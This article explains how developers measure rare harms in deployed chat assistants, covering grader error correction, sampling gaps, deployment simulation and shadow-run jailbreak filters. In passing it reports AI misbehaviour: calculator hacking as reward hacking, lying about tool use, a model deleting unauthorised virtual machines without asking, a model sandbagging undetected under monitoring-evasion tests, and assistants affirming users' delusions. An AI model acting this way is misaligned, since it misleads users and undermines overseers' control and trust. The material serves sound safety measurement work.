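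### From a definition to a flagged rate

The definition of a harm has to settle borderline cases before grading starts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied "disempowerment" in conversations with Claude, meaning that a user ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. They rated the disempowerment in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For false beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Role-play doesn't count, and confident agreement is worse than hedged agreement. To find the boundaries between levels, they had Claude invent examples and ask a researcher to rate them until the researcher's standard was clear.

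The developer then samples at random from all the conversations it is allowed to use. If the claim is about users, the developer should sample users instead, because a random sample of conversations picks heavy users more often. Sampling from whole weeks is better than sampling from scattered days, since people ask different things at weekends.

Grading every sampled conversation with a strong model is expensive, so teams often use a cheaper model to screen them first. Sharma and colleagues sampled about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 selected 110,233 of them, about 7 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screener missed about 12 per cent of those that the stronger model rated moderate or severe. The grader's error rate should include these losses. If a screener keeps 88 per cent of harmful conversations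 and the grader catches 90 per cent of those, together they catch only about 79 per cent.

Many graders produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a conversation is flagged. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold for monitors that can interrupt a reply while the model is still writing it. Its simplest rule uses conversations already labelled as safe and picks the most sensitive threshold at which (false alarms + 1) / (safe conversations + 1) stays within a target. A target of 0.2 per cent therefore needs at least 499 safe conversations, even if none of them sets off an alarm. No threshold can make up for a weak grader. A general-purpose safety classifier caught fewer than 80 per cent of the harmful conversations in one dataset, while a classifier trained for its task caught nearly all of them in another.

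### Correcting the count

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The flags in a sample come from both groups:

observed rate = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving this for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

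Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it when a disease test makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI graders.

Suppose the developer of the chat assistant samples 1 million conversations, and the grader flags 3,000 of them, or 0.30 per cent, for endorsing a false belief. Human checks have put its sensitivity at 80 per cent and its specificity at 99.8 per cent. The corrected figure is

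(0.003 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.798 ≈ 0.125 per cent

About 1,250 conversations were therefore harmful. The grader flagged 1,000 of them, missed 250 and wrongly flagged about 2,000 harmless ones, so only about a third of its flags were correct.

Now suppose the specificity is 99.6 per cent, a difference of one mistake in 500 harmless conversations from the previous figure. The grader should then flag about 4,000 conversations by mistake even if the assistant never endorses a false belief. It flagged only 3,000, so the formula gives a prevalence of −0.126 per cent. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, this happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. A negative prevalence is meaningless, and the developer shouldn't round it up to zero and announce that the assistant is safe, because the measurement can't show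 whether the behaviour occurs.

The same kind of error hardly matters when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 82.5 per cent and a specificity of 94.2 per cent. The classifier flagged 26.1 per cent of the skills, and correcting for its errors raised the figure only to 26.5 per cent. In every 1,000 skills, it missed about 46 flawed ones and wrongly flagged about 43 sound ones, so the errors nearly cancelled. If a behaviour occurred in only 0.125 per cent of conversations, a grader with the same error rates would flag 5.9 per cent of conversations, 47 times the true rate.

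A developer counting rare harm may therefore do better with a stricter threshold. Suppose the stricter version catches only half of the harmful conversations but wrongly flags just 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. It would flag about 725 of the million conversations, and 86 per cent of those flags would be correct. Missing more cases makes it a poor way to detect users in danger, but the developer can correct the count if it knows how common the misses are.

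A grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, is often unknown. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and on one dataset it flagged nothing. A flagged rate of zero doesn't show that failures are rare, because a grader that misses every failure and raises no false alarms will flag nothing whatever the true rate. The formula that corrects the flagged rate for the grader's errors then becomes zero divided by zero, and only independent human labels can put a limit on the true rate. Sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the count, so the share of failure patterns caught can't be used to correct a rate per message.

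### How wide the range should be

In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from the check on the grader. Chance variation in the sample of 1 million barely affects the 0.30 per cent figure. If the grader wrongly flagged one of 500 conversations that reviewers had labelled harmless, its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.005 to 1.1 per cent, which would put the corrected prevalence anywhere from zero to 0.37 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 40 of 20,000, the range for prevalence would narrow to about 0.04 to 0.2 per cent, still a fivefold difference.

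Reviewing a sample of the flagged conversations reduces the human labels needed from 20,000 to 350. If reviewers read a random 300 of the 3,000 flagged conversations and confirm 100 as harmful, then about 1,000 of all the flags are correct, and the developer no longer needs to know the grader's specificity. Dividing 1,000 by the grader's sensitivity of 80 per cent gives the same estimate of 1,250 harmful conversations. If that sensitivity comes from 50 known harmful conversations, of which the grader caught 40, the range for the harm rate is roughly 0.10 to 0.16 per cent.

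The 50 known cases are hard to collect because, at a prevalence of 0.125 per cent, reviewers would have to read about 40,000 random conversations to find them. Teams therefore use cases from complaints, from earlier graders or from examples they invent, which are often blatant and so easier to catch. If the grader catches only half of the cases in real traffic, the true prevalence is 0.2 per cent, outside the range the developer reported.

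A bootstrap can combine the uncertainties by repeating the calculation many times with slightly different data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The grader, GPT-5.4, had correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed. It also drew a new sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the small number of checks, and used them to correct the estimate for the grader's errors. The middle 95 per cent of the results formed the interval. The developer of an assistant would draw users instead of papers, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

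Even a carefully calculated interval can be too narrow when the behaviour is rare. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) simulated antibody surveys and applied a version of the correction to them that also adjusted for unrepresentative samples. In one setting, 1 per cent of people had antibodies, and the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 99 per cent. In 200 simulations of this setting, only 59 per cent of the 95% intervals contained the true prevalence.

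The correction also treats human labels as the truth. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged replies to people in mental distress agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If every judgment had a right answer, and clinicians were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, that level of agreement would mean each was right about 82 to 87 per cent of the time. For judgments like these, a developer should have several people label each case and report how often they disagree.

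### Anthropic Insights

Checking flags by hand requires someone to read users' conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without reading them. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

A researcher writes a set of questions, such as whether the assistant ever pushed back on the user, and Claude answers each one for every conversation in the sample. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. For open questions, such as what the user was working on, Claude writes a short answer. The tool converts these short answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar answers, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude checks the descriptions for identifying details. Researchers see the descriptions and counts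 but not the conversations.

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a second version of Clio for safety work that can link results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

The tool is good at finding problems nobody thought to look for. It found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also revealed mistakes in the company's existing safety classifiers. They sometimes missed prohibited content in translation requests, and they flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

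This method is much less reliable for measuring how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the known errors. If a question asks what the assistant did wrong and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude finds a fault in every conversation, so 10,000 faultless conversations would produce 10,000 reported problems, sorted into groups with alarming names. The instructions for naming groups make this worse because they slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, so ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

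When Anthropic checked the original system by hand, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. But that check covered only questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic has published no such figure for questions about the assistant's behaviour or the user's feelings, and warns people not to cite the 3 per cent for them. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although roughly 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. And because the tool drops very small groups or merges them with others, a harm that affects a handful of people may disappear from the results.

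The results depend heavily on how a question is worded, and nobody can read the conversations to check whether Claude applied it as intended. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions from outside researchers worked well on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where people do less casual and creative writing. Anthropic's staff normally revise their questions many times over several weeks.

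Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, and suggests using the open groups afterwards to see what each category contains. Sharma and colleagues worked in this order. The developer still has to check the classifier against human labels, on conversations it has permission to read.

### What companies have found

The largest published estimates come from OpenAI, which looked for signs of distress or attachment in users, and from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, who looked mainly for conversations that could disempower users.

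| Source and behaviour | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | – |
| OpenAI: signs of suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | – |
| OpenAI: possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | – |
| Sharma and colleagues: severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | – | – | 0.076% |
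| Sharma and colleagues: signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | – | – | 0.048% |
| Sharma and colleagues: signs that the user had acted against their own values | – | – | 0.018% |
| Sharma and colleagues: severe vulnerability in the user | – | – | About 0.3% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the shares can't be added up. The share of users with signs of suicidal planning or intent includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

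In its announcement, OpenAI gives no sample sizes, uncertainty intervals or error rates for these estimates, and doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for such errors. For psychosis and mania, a grader that wrongly flagged 1 message in 10,000 could produce the whole 0.01 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change the numbers considerably. The estimates also describe users' state, which may have predated the conversation, and don't show that ChatGPT caused it or replied badly.

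OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in difficult mental health conversations, and by about 80 per cent where users showed emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before and after the update. A fall of 65 per cent could mean from 20 per cent of replies to 7 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad advice.

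Sharma and colleagues, who published far more of their method, found that the potential for disempowerment depended strongly on the subject. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for it, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the worst cases, Claude assured users that they were prophets or that their families were spying on them. The study found that 0.076 per cent of conversations could seriously distort someone's beliefs, which would be 7,600 a day for an assistant with 10 million daily conversations.

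Sharma and colleagues checked the grader on only 50 conversations, which one person also rated on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as that person 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The conversations came from users who had given feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked severe. A set like this can show that the grader broadly applies the scale correctly, but it is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic. The 0.076 per cent rated severe amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1 in 97 of those that passed the screener. If the grader wrongly rated 1 per cent of those that passed as severe, mistakes could account for nearly the whole figure. The published intervals, such as 0.045 to 0.052 per cent for distorted beliefs that users had adopted, cover only chance variation in the sample. The researchers caution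 against treating their rates as precise.

The figures could also be too low, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so, and one who still believes a false story has no reason to report it. Establishing whether use harms people requires a different study design that follows users over time.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of personal-guidance conversations. That rate is more than a hundred times the earlier 0.076 per cent, but it covers milder behaviour in a much narrower set of conversations.

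### Conversations the sample leaves out

A random sample represents only the pool of conversations it was drawn from. Sharma and colleagues used Claude.ai's consumer traffic. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and customers of its API, which lets other companies build on the model. The pilot's Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Williams and colleagues had similar gaps in their ChatGPT data.

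These gaps matter most when the missing conversations differ from the rest. A companion app for lonely teenagers, built on the API, might have a much higher rate of harmful conversations than the developer's own consumer product, but none of them would be in the sample. If 0.125 per cent of consumer conversations are harmful, compared with 0.5 per cent of all others, and consumer traffic makes up 70 per cent of the total, the overall prevalence is about 0.24 per cent. The developer would report 0.125 per cent, about half the overall figure, because it sampled only consumer traffic.

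Users who opt out may be unusually careful or have more to hide. Deleted chats are probably not a random selection either. Suppose 1,500 of 1 million conversations are harmful, and users delete 40 per cent of the harmful ones, out of shame or anger, but only 5 per cent of the others. A developer that samples the remaining conversations will find a prevalence of about 0.095 per cent instead of the true 0.15 per cent.

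The developer can't recover conversations that it has no right to keep. It can draw its sample quickly, before users delete many conversations, if its privacy promises allow this. It can also count how many conversations each exclusion removes, and ask business customers to run the same grader on their own traffic and report only the totals. Where none of this is possible, it should state the result as a rate for the conversations it could sample, and calculate what the overall rate would be if harm were several times more common in the missing ones.

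### Detecting a change and finding its cause

To detect a change, the developer repeats the measurement every week with the same definition, sample size and grader. With 3,000 flags expected in each sample of 1 million, chance alone moves the count by more than about 110 in one week out of twenty. A developer that investigated every such week would have two or three false alarms a year. Waiting for a difference of 165 reduces this to about one false alarm in seven years, but the developer may notice small changes late. These limits assume that conversations are independent. If a few users produce many of the flags, the developer should set wider limits, based on how much the count varied in past weeks.

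Suppose the number of flags rises to 3,200. If the grader is as accurate as before, the number of harmful conversations has risen from 1,250 to about 1,500. Alternatively, harm may be unchanged and the grader's false-alarm rate may have risen from 0.20 to 0.22 per cent, perhaps because users have started asking for a new kind of fiction. Reviewers can tell these explanations apart by reading a sample of the flags. About 37.5 per cent will be real if harm has increased, and about 31 per cent if false alarms have. Because this difference is small, the sample needs to contain around 1,000 flags. Running the grader again on a fixed set of labelled conversations will also show whether someone has changed the grader itself.

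A more serious error arises when a new version of the assistant changes the grader's error rates. If the new version writes more subtly, the grader might catch 60 per cent of its harmful conversations instead of 80, and raise half as many false alarms. The flagged rate would then fall from 0.30 to 0.22 per cent even if the true prevalence rose from 0.125 to 0.2 per cent. Correcting the flagged rate with the old error rates would give an estimated prevalence of 0.025 per cent, so the developer would report that harm had fallen by 80 per cent when it had risen by 60.

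Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. He used AI graders to compare how accurately two models answered questions from a standard test. On biology questions, one grader's accuracy was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). When he used a single set of grader error rates for both models, a comparison in the weaker of his two subjects favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence. The developer should therefore check the grader separately on each version's replies.

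OpenAI's figures are hard to combine into a trend. *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25 per cent fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, and the 65 per cent reduction came later. Combining the two would give a total fall of almost three-quarters only if OpenAI had used the same definition and grader on similar conversations. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

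Once the developer is sure that harm has increased, it has to find out whether the model or its users changed. The mix of topics is the easiest thing to check. For example, harm might occur in 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and 1 per cent of all others. If the share about relationships then rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the overall rate rises from 1.7 to 2.05 per cent, even though the assistant behaves exactly as before. The developer can remove this effect by calculating each week's rate with the same mix of topics.

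Within a topic, the developer can separate what users bring from how the assistant responds. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations open with a false belief and the assistant endorses the belief in an eighth of those, or 0.125 per cent of all conversations. If the share opening with a false belief rises to 1.5 per cent and the assistant still endorses an eighth, the overall rate rises to 0.1875 per cent, and users account for the increase. The opening message is useful here because users write it before the assistant replies, though the model can still affect it indirectly, since a flattering version may attract people who want flattery. The developer can get stronger evidence by comparing versions over the same days or having the new model answer old messages.

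Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. In trying to explain the increase, they found that riskier topics had become more common, but the rates within those topics had risen too, so the change in topics could not account for all of it. A new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump, but the increase took several months.

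The people giving ratings may have changed as well. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, and 300 of these are disempowering. Users rated 5,000 of the 10,000 because the assistant failed at a basic task. If a better model cuts the ratings for basic failures to 2,000, the total falls to 7,000, and the same 300 cases rise from 3 to 4.3 per cent of it. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues concluded that there were probably several causes, which they couldn't separate.

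### Complaints and incident reports

The same ratings show that user feedback can be a poor measure of some harms, and that it works best for harms people notice and dislike. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted, or made moral judgements, against their own values. Those signs often included expressions of regret.

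Incident reports from families, doctors, courts or journalists can reveal consequences that never appear in a chat, such as a hospital admission. They may also cover business customers and deleted conversations. But they arrive late, and their number depends on publicity. A rise from two reports one month to ten the next, after a television documentary, doesn't show that harm increased fivefold. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, so the reports can't show how common the harm is.

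Complaints and reports can still improve the next measurement. If reviewers confirm 60 complaints that the system endorsed a false belief, and the grader had flagged 48 of those conversations, its sensitivity on them is 80 per cent. The 12 it missed are worth reading closely because they may share a feature, such as a language or a style of flattery, that the grader's instructions don't cover. The developer can then search the random sample for similar conversations.

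## Predicting live behaviour without exposing users

Passive monitoring finds harm only after users have encountered it. A developer can learn some of the same things earlier by running the new version on real requests without showing users its answers. Deployment simulation does this with past conversations, while shadow running tests a new model or safeguard on live traffic.

### Replaying past conversations

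Williams and colleagues describe deployment simulation in five steps. The developer of the chat assistant would carry them out like this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new version write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Have another model read these replies and look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
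4. Add any new kind to the list, fix the grader's instructions for every kind, and record how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the new version goes on sale, run the same graders on its live traffic and compare the rates with the forecast.

For example, if 120 of 100,000 regenerated replies endorse a false belief, the developer forecasts a rate of 0.12 per cent. The last step uses the forecast to test the method, so a developer that skips it does not know how far to trust the forecast.

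The study used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its live results, and reconstructed forecasts for earlier releases afterwards.

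### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

For a decision about release, the direction of a change may matter more than the exact rate. Where the live rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 (54 per cent) for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation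 still looks better, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages.

Even so, the data did not support the researchers' main preregistered claim, that the simulation would forecast more accurately than assuming no change from the previous model. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's live rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4's live rate |
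|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The preregistered score measured how surprising the live counts would have been if the forecast were true, so it penalised large errors on common misbehaviours most heavily. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as its predecessor, which improved its score. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve when they became more common, and this error lowered the score by slightly more than the correct prediction had raised it. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall.

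A simple forecast that assumes no change is also hard to beat when rates change little. In the 9 categories whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation came closer than the simple forecast in only 3. In the other 11, it came closer in 8. This is encouraging because developers most need to foresee large changes, but they learn which categories have changed only after release.

The team's second claim was that the simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than forecasts based on the difficult prompts, but the strength of the evidence depended heavily on the details of the analysis. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. For those forecasts, if the two methods were equally good, there would have been a 13 per cent chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed. After the release, but before looking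 at the live results, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which cut that figure to 0.6 per cent. It then found a mistake that had made the rival forecasts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the figure to 4.7 per cent. Because the team made this correction after seeing the results, Williams and colleagues say the finding should not be treated as confirmed.

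### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

GPT-5.1 began using its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The result may be right, but a user who believes the model looked something up may trust the answer more than they should.

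Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated search found it, so the method could have given a warning. But the simulation wrongly implied that the rate of calculator hacking would fall by about 85 per cent with GPT-5.4, when in fact it more than tripled.

A forecast can miss because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because users ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own period of use. Suppose the chat assistant's developer does the same and finds these rates of endorsing false beliefs:

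- 10 per 100,000 when the new version answers the old version's conversations
- 20 per 100,000 when it answers conversations from its own period of use, still in simulation
- 60 per 100,000 in live use

The first two rates come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so they differ by a factor of 2 because the conversations changed. The last two come from the same model over the same period, so they differ by a factor of 3 because of the environment. Multiplied, these factors give the full error, a factor of 6. If the live rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled and the forecast would have looked perfect.

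For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. The finding is encouraging for the method because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

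The system card for GPT-5.6, its safety report, reports that even after the repair, OpenAI found a median error of 1.5 when it simulated the previous model, GPT-5.5, on that model's own conversations. OpenAI therefore compared two simulations with each other rather than a simulation with live use. If the environment halves the measured rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI used this comparison to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new series, would misrepresent its work as complete about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5. The comparison fails if the environment affects one model more than the other, as it might if only one has learned to misuse a particular tool.

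OpenAI also reported that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old simulation until the live results are in.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replaying real conversations also removes most of the clues that reveal a test. To measure this, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each one came from real use or from an evaluation. This detector labelled 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with between 98.9 and 100 per cent for each kind of traditional evaluation. The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help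 with schoolwork.

The figure for simulated conversations was 5.1 per cent, almost the same as for real ones. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. In 62 to 76 per cent of the alignment tests, it included discussion of how the model's work was overseen. The rate in live use was 0.12 per cent, and the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

The detector could only identify differences that GPT-5.2 could recognise, and a more capable model might find others. Faulty tools are one possible clue that an interaction is simulated. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' announcement wrote that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulation.

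Models' written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. If such a model rarely mentions being tested in its reasoning, that will therefore be weaker evidence that it is unaware of the test than it was for GPT-5.2.

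### When the model can act on the world

A developer can keep a text-only reply in its own files, but an agent also calls tools, which can affect real systems. Suppose a user once asked an agent to free some space on a server, and the old version deleted temporary files. During the replay, the new version tries to delete a different folder. If the command reaches the real server, the test causes the damage it was meant to predict. If the developer blocks the command, the model gets an error it would not have received in real use, which may change its next actions.

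OpenAI's partial remedy is to have another model write what the tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one, and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator a record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. After all these additions, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

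That result covers only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code. The record of the original run also helps less when the new model takes a very different path, and a new danger may well appear on such a path. In the later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge chose the simulated run 42 per cent of the time.

The GPT-5.6 simulation correctly predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran its clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of an early version of Sol, which made this forecast easier than one based only on an older model's traffic.

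### Running a safeguard in the shadows

In shadow running, the developer sends a copy of each live request to the new component, records the result and gives the user the existing system's response. The test uses live requests instead of old conversations, so the mix of requests is up to date. The method suits safeguards particularly well, because a filter that only records its decisions doesn't alter the conversation it is checking.

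Anthropic used it for a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter, which targets requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter has two stages. First, a calculation that takes very little compute scores every exchange from the model's internal activity while the model is writing. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

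Anthropic ran this filter in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues describe the flagged queries as "refused", although a filter in shadow normally records only what it would have refused. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the first stage would pass 550,000 to the second, and the system would block 5,000.

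An earlier version of Anthropic's filter had refused 0.38 per cent of traffic, so the improvement looks more than sevenfold. The gain is smaller against the company's implementation of the previous design, which refused 0.073 per cent. An intermediate version refused only 0.036 per cent but used about eight times as much computing power as the final one.

The shadow run showed that the filter would have wrongly blocked no more than 1 in 2,000 ordinary requests, give or take chance variation, even if every flag was a mistake. It could not show how many dangerous requests the filter missed, because a month of ordinary traffic may contain few serious attacks and nobody has a list of the ones that went unnoticed. Anthropic measured this separately by paying people to attack the system. They found one serious weakness in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, but no single technique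 that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

Attackers also learn from refusals and reword requests that fail. A filter in shadow mode blocks nothing, so it doesn't prompt this rewording. Once it starts blocking, the developer should expect more attempts to get past it, and more repeated requests from honest users it has blocked by mistake.

A developer replacing one filter with another can learn more by reading the requests on which they disagree than by comparing only how many each flags. Suppose that, out of 10 million requests a day, the old filter flags 20,000 and the new one 5,000, including 4,000 that both flag. Reviewers read 200 of the 16,000 requests that only the old filter flagged and find 10 harmful ones. They also read 200 of the 1,000 that only the new filter flagged and find 100 harmful ones. The new filter would then let through about 800 harmful requests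 a day that the old one stops, and catch about 500 that the old one misses. The developer can now decide whether flagging about 14,700 fewer ordinary requests a day is worth letting through about 300 more harmful ones. The number of harmful requests that both filters miss remains unknown.

If the new filter flags a dangerous answer that the old one allowed, someone should be able to act on it before the study ends.

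### What neither method can show

Both methods miss very rare harm unless the developer examines an enormous number of conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With 10 million messages a day, harm just below that rate could occur almost 50 times daily. Replaying more conversations would lower the limit, in line with the rule of three, but the grader's false alarms would soon outnumber the real cases.

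A replay leaves out uses that nobody has tried yet. A model that can manage a bank account for the first time will attract requests that its predecessor's users never made. Changes in users' requests caused only modest errors across the GPT-5 series, but Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a jump in capability. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives an idea of how large the errors could be. It replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, when few people used AI for long tasks with tools. The errors for the misbehaviours most closely tied to such tasks were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Shadow running uses current requests, but people write those requests for the old version, knowing what it can do.

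Both methods can miss problems that build up over a long conversation, because they usually have the new model write only one reply and take everything before it from the old model. If the old model corrected a user's mistake at the start, the new model sees that correction when it answers a later message. In real use, the new model might have endorsed the mistake and then stuck to it. Suppose the new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of endorsing a false belief in each reply until it first does so, and then endorses it in half its later replies. If the old model never endorsed false beliefs, a simulation would give a rate of 0.1 per cent of replies. In real conversations with ten replies each, the rate would be about 0.3 per cent.

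In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This may hold for average rates but not for harms that build up slowly, such as emotional reliance. The simulation failed to predict that emotional reliance would rise in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also tests long conversations with a model that plays a troubled user and replies to the assistant. On the mental health version of this test, 98.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, but only 82 per cent of GPT-5.5's did. OpenAI made the conversations deliberately difficult, so these figures do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

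A simulated user is still one model's prediction of how a person would respond. If the assistant wrongly confirms that someone can stop taking a medicine, that person might stop, ask a pharmacist or argue back, and neither method can show which of these they would do.

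## Comparing two versions on randomly assigned users

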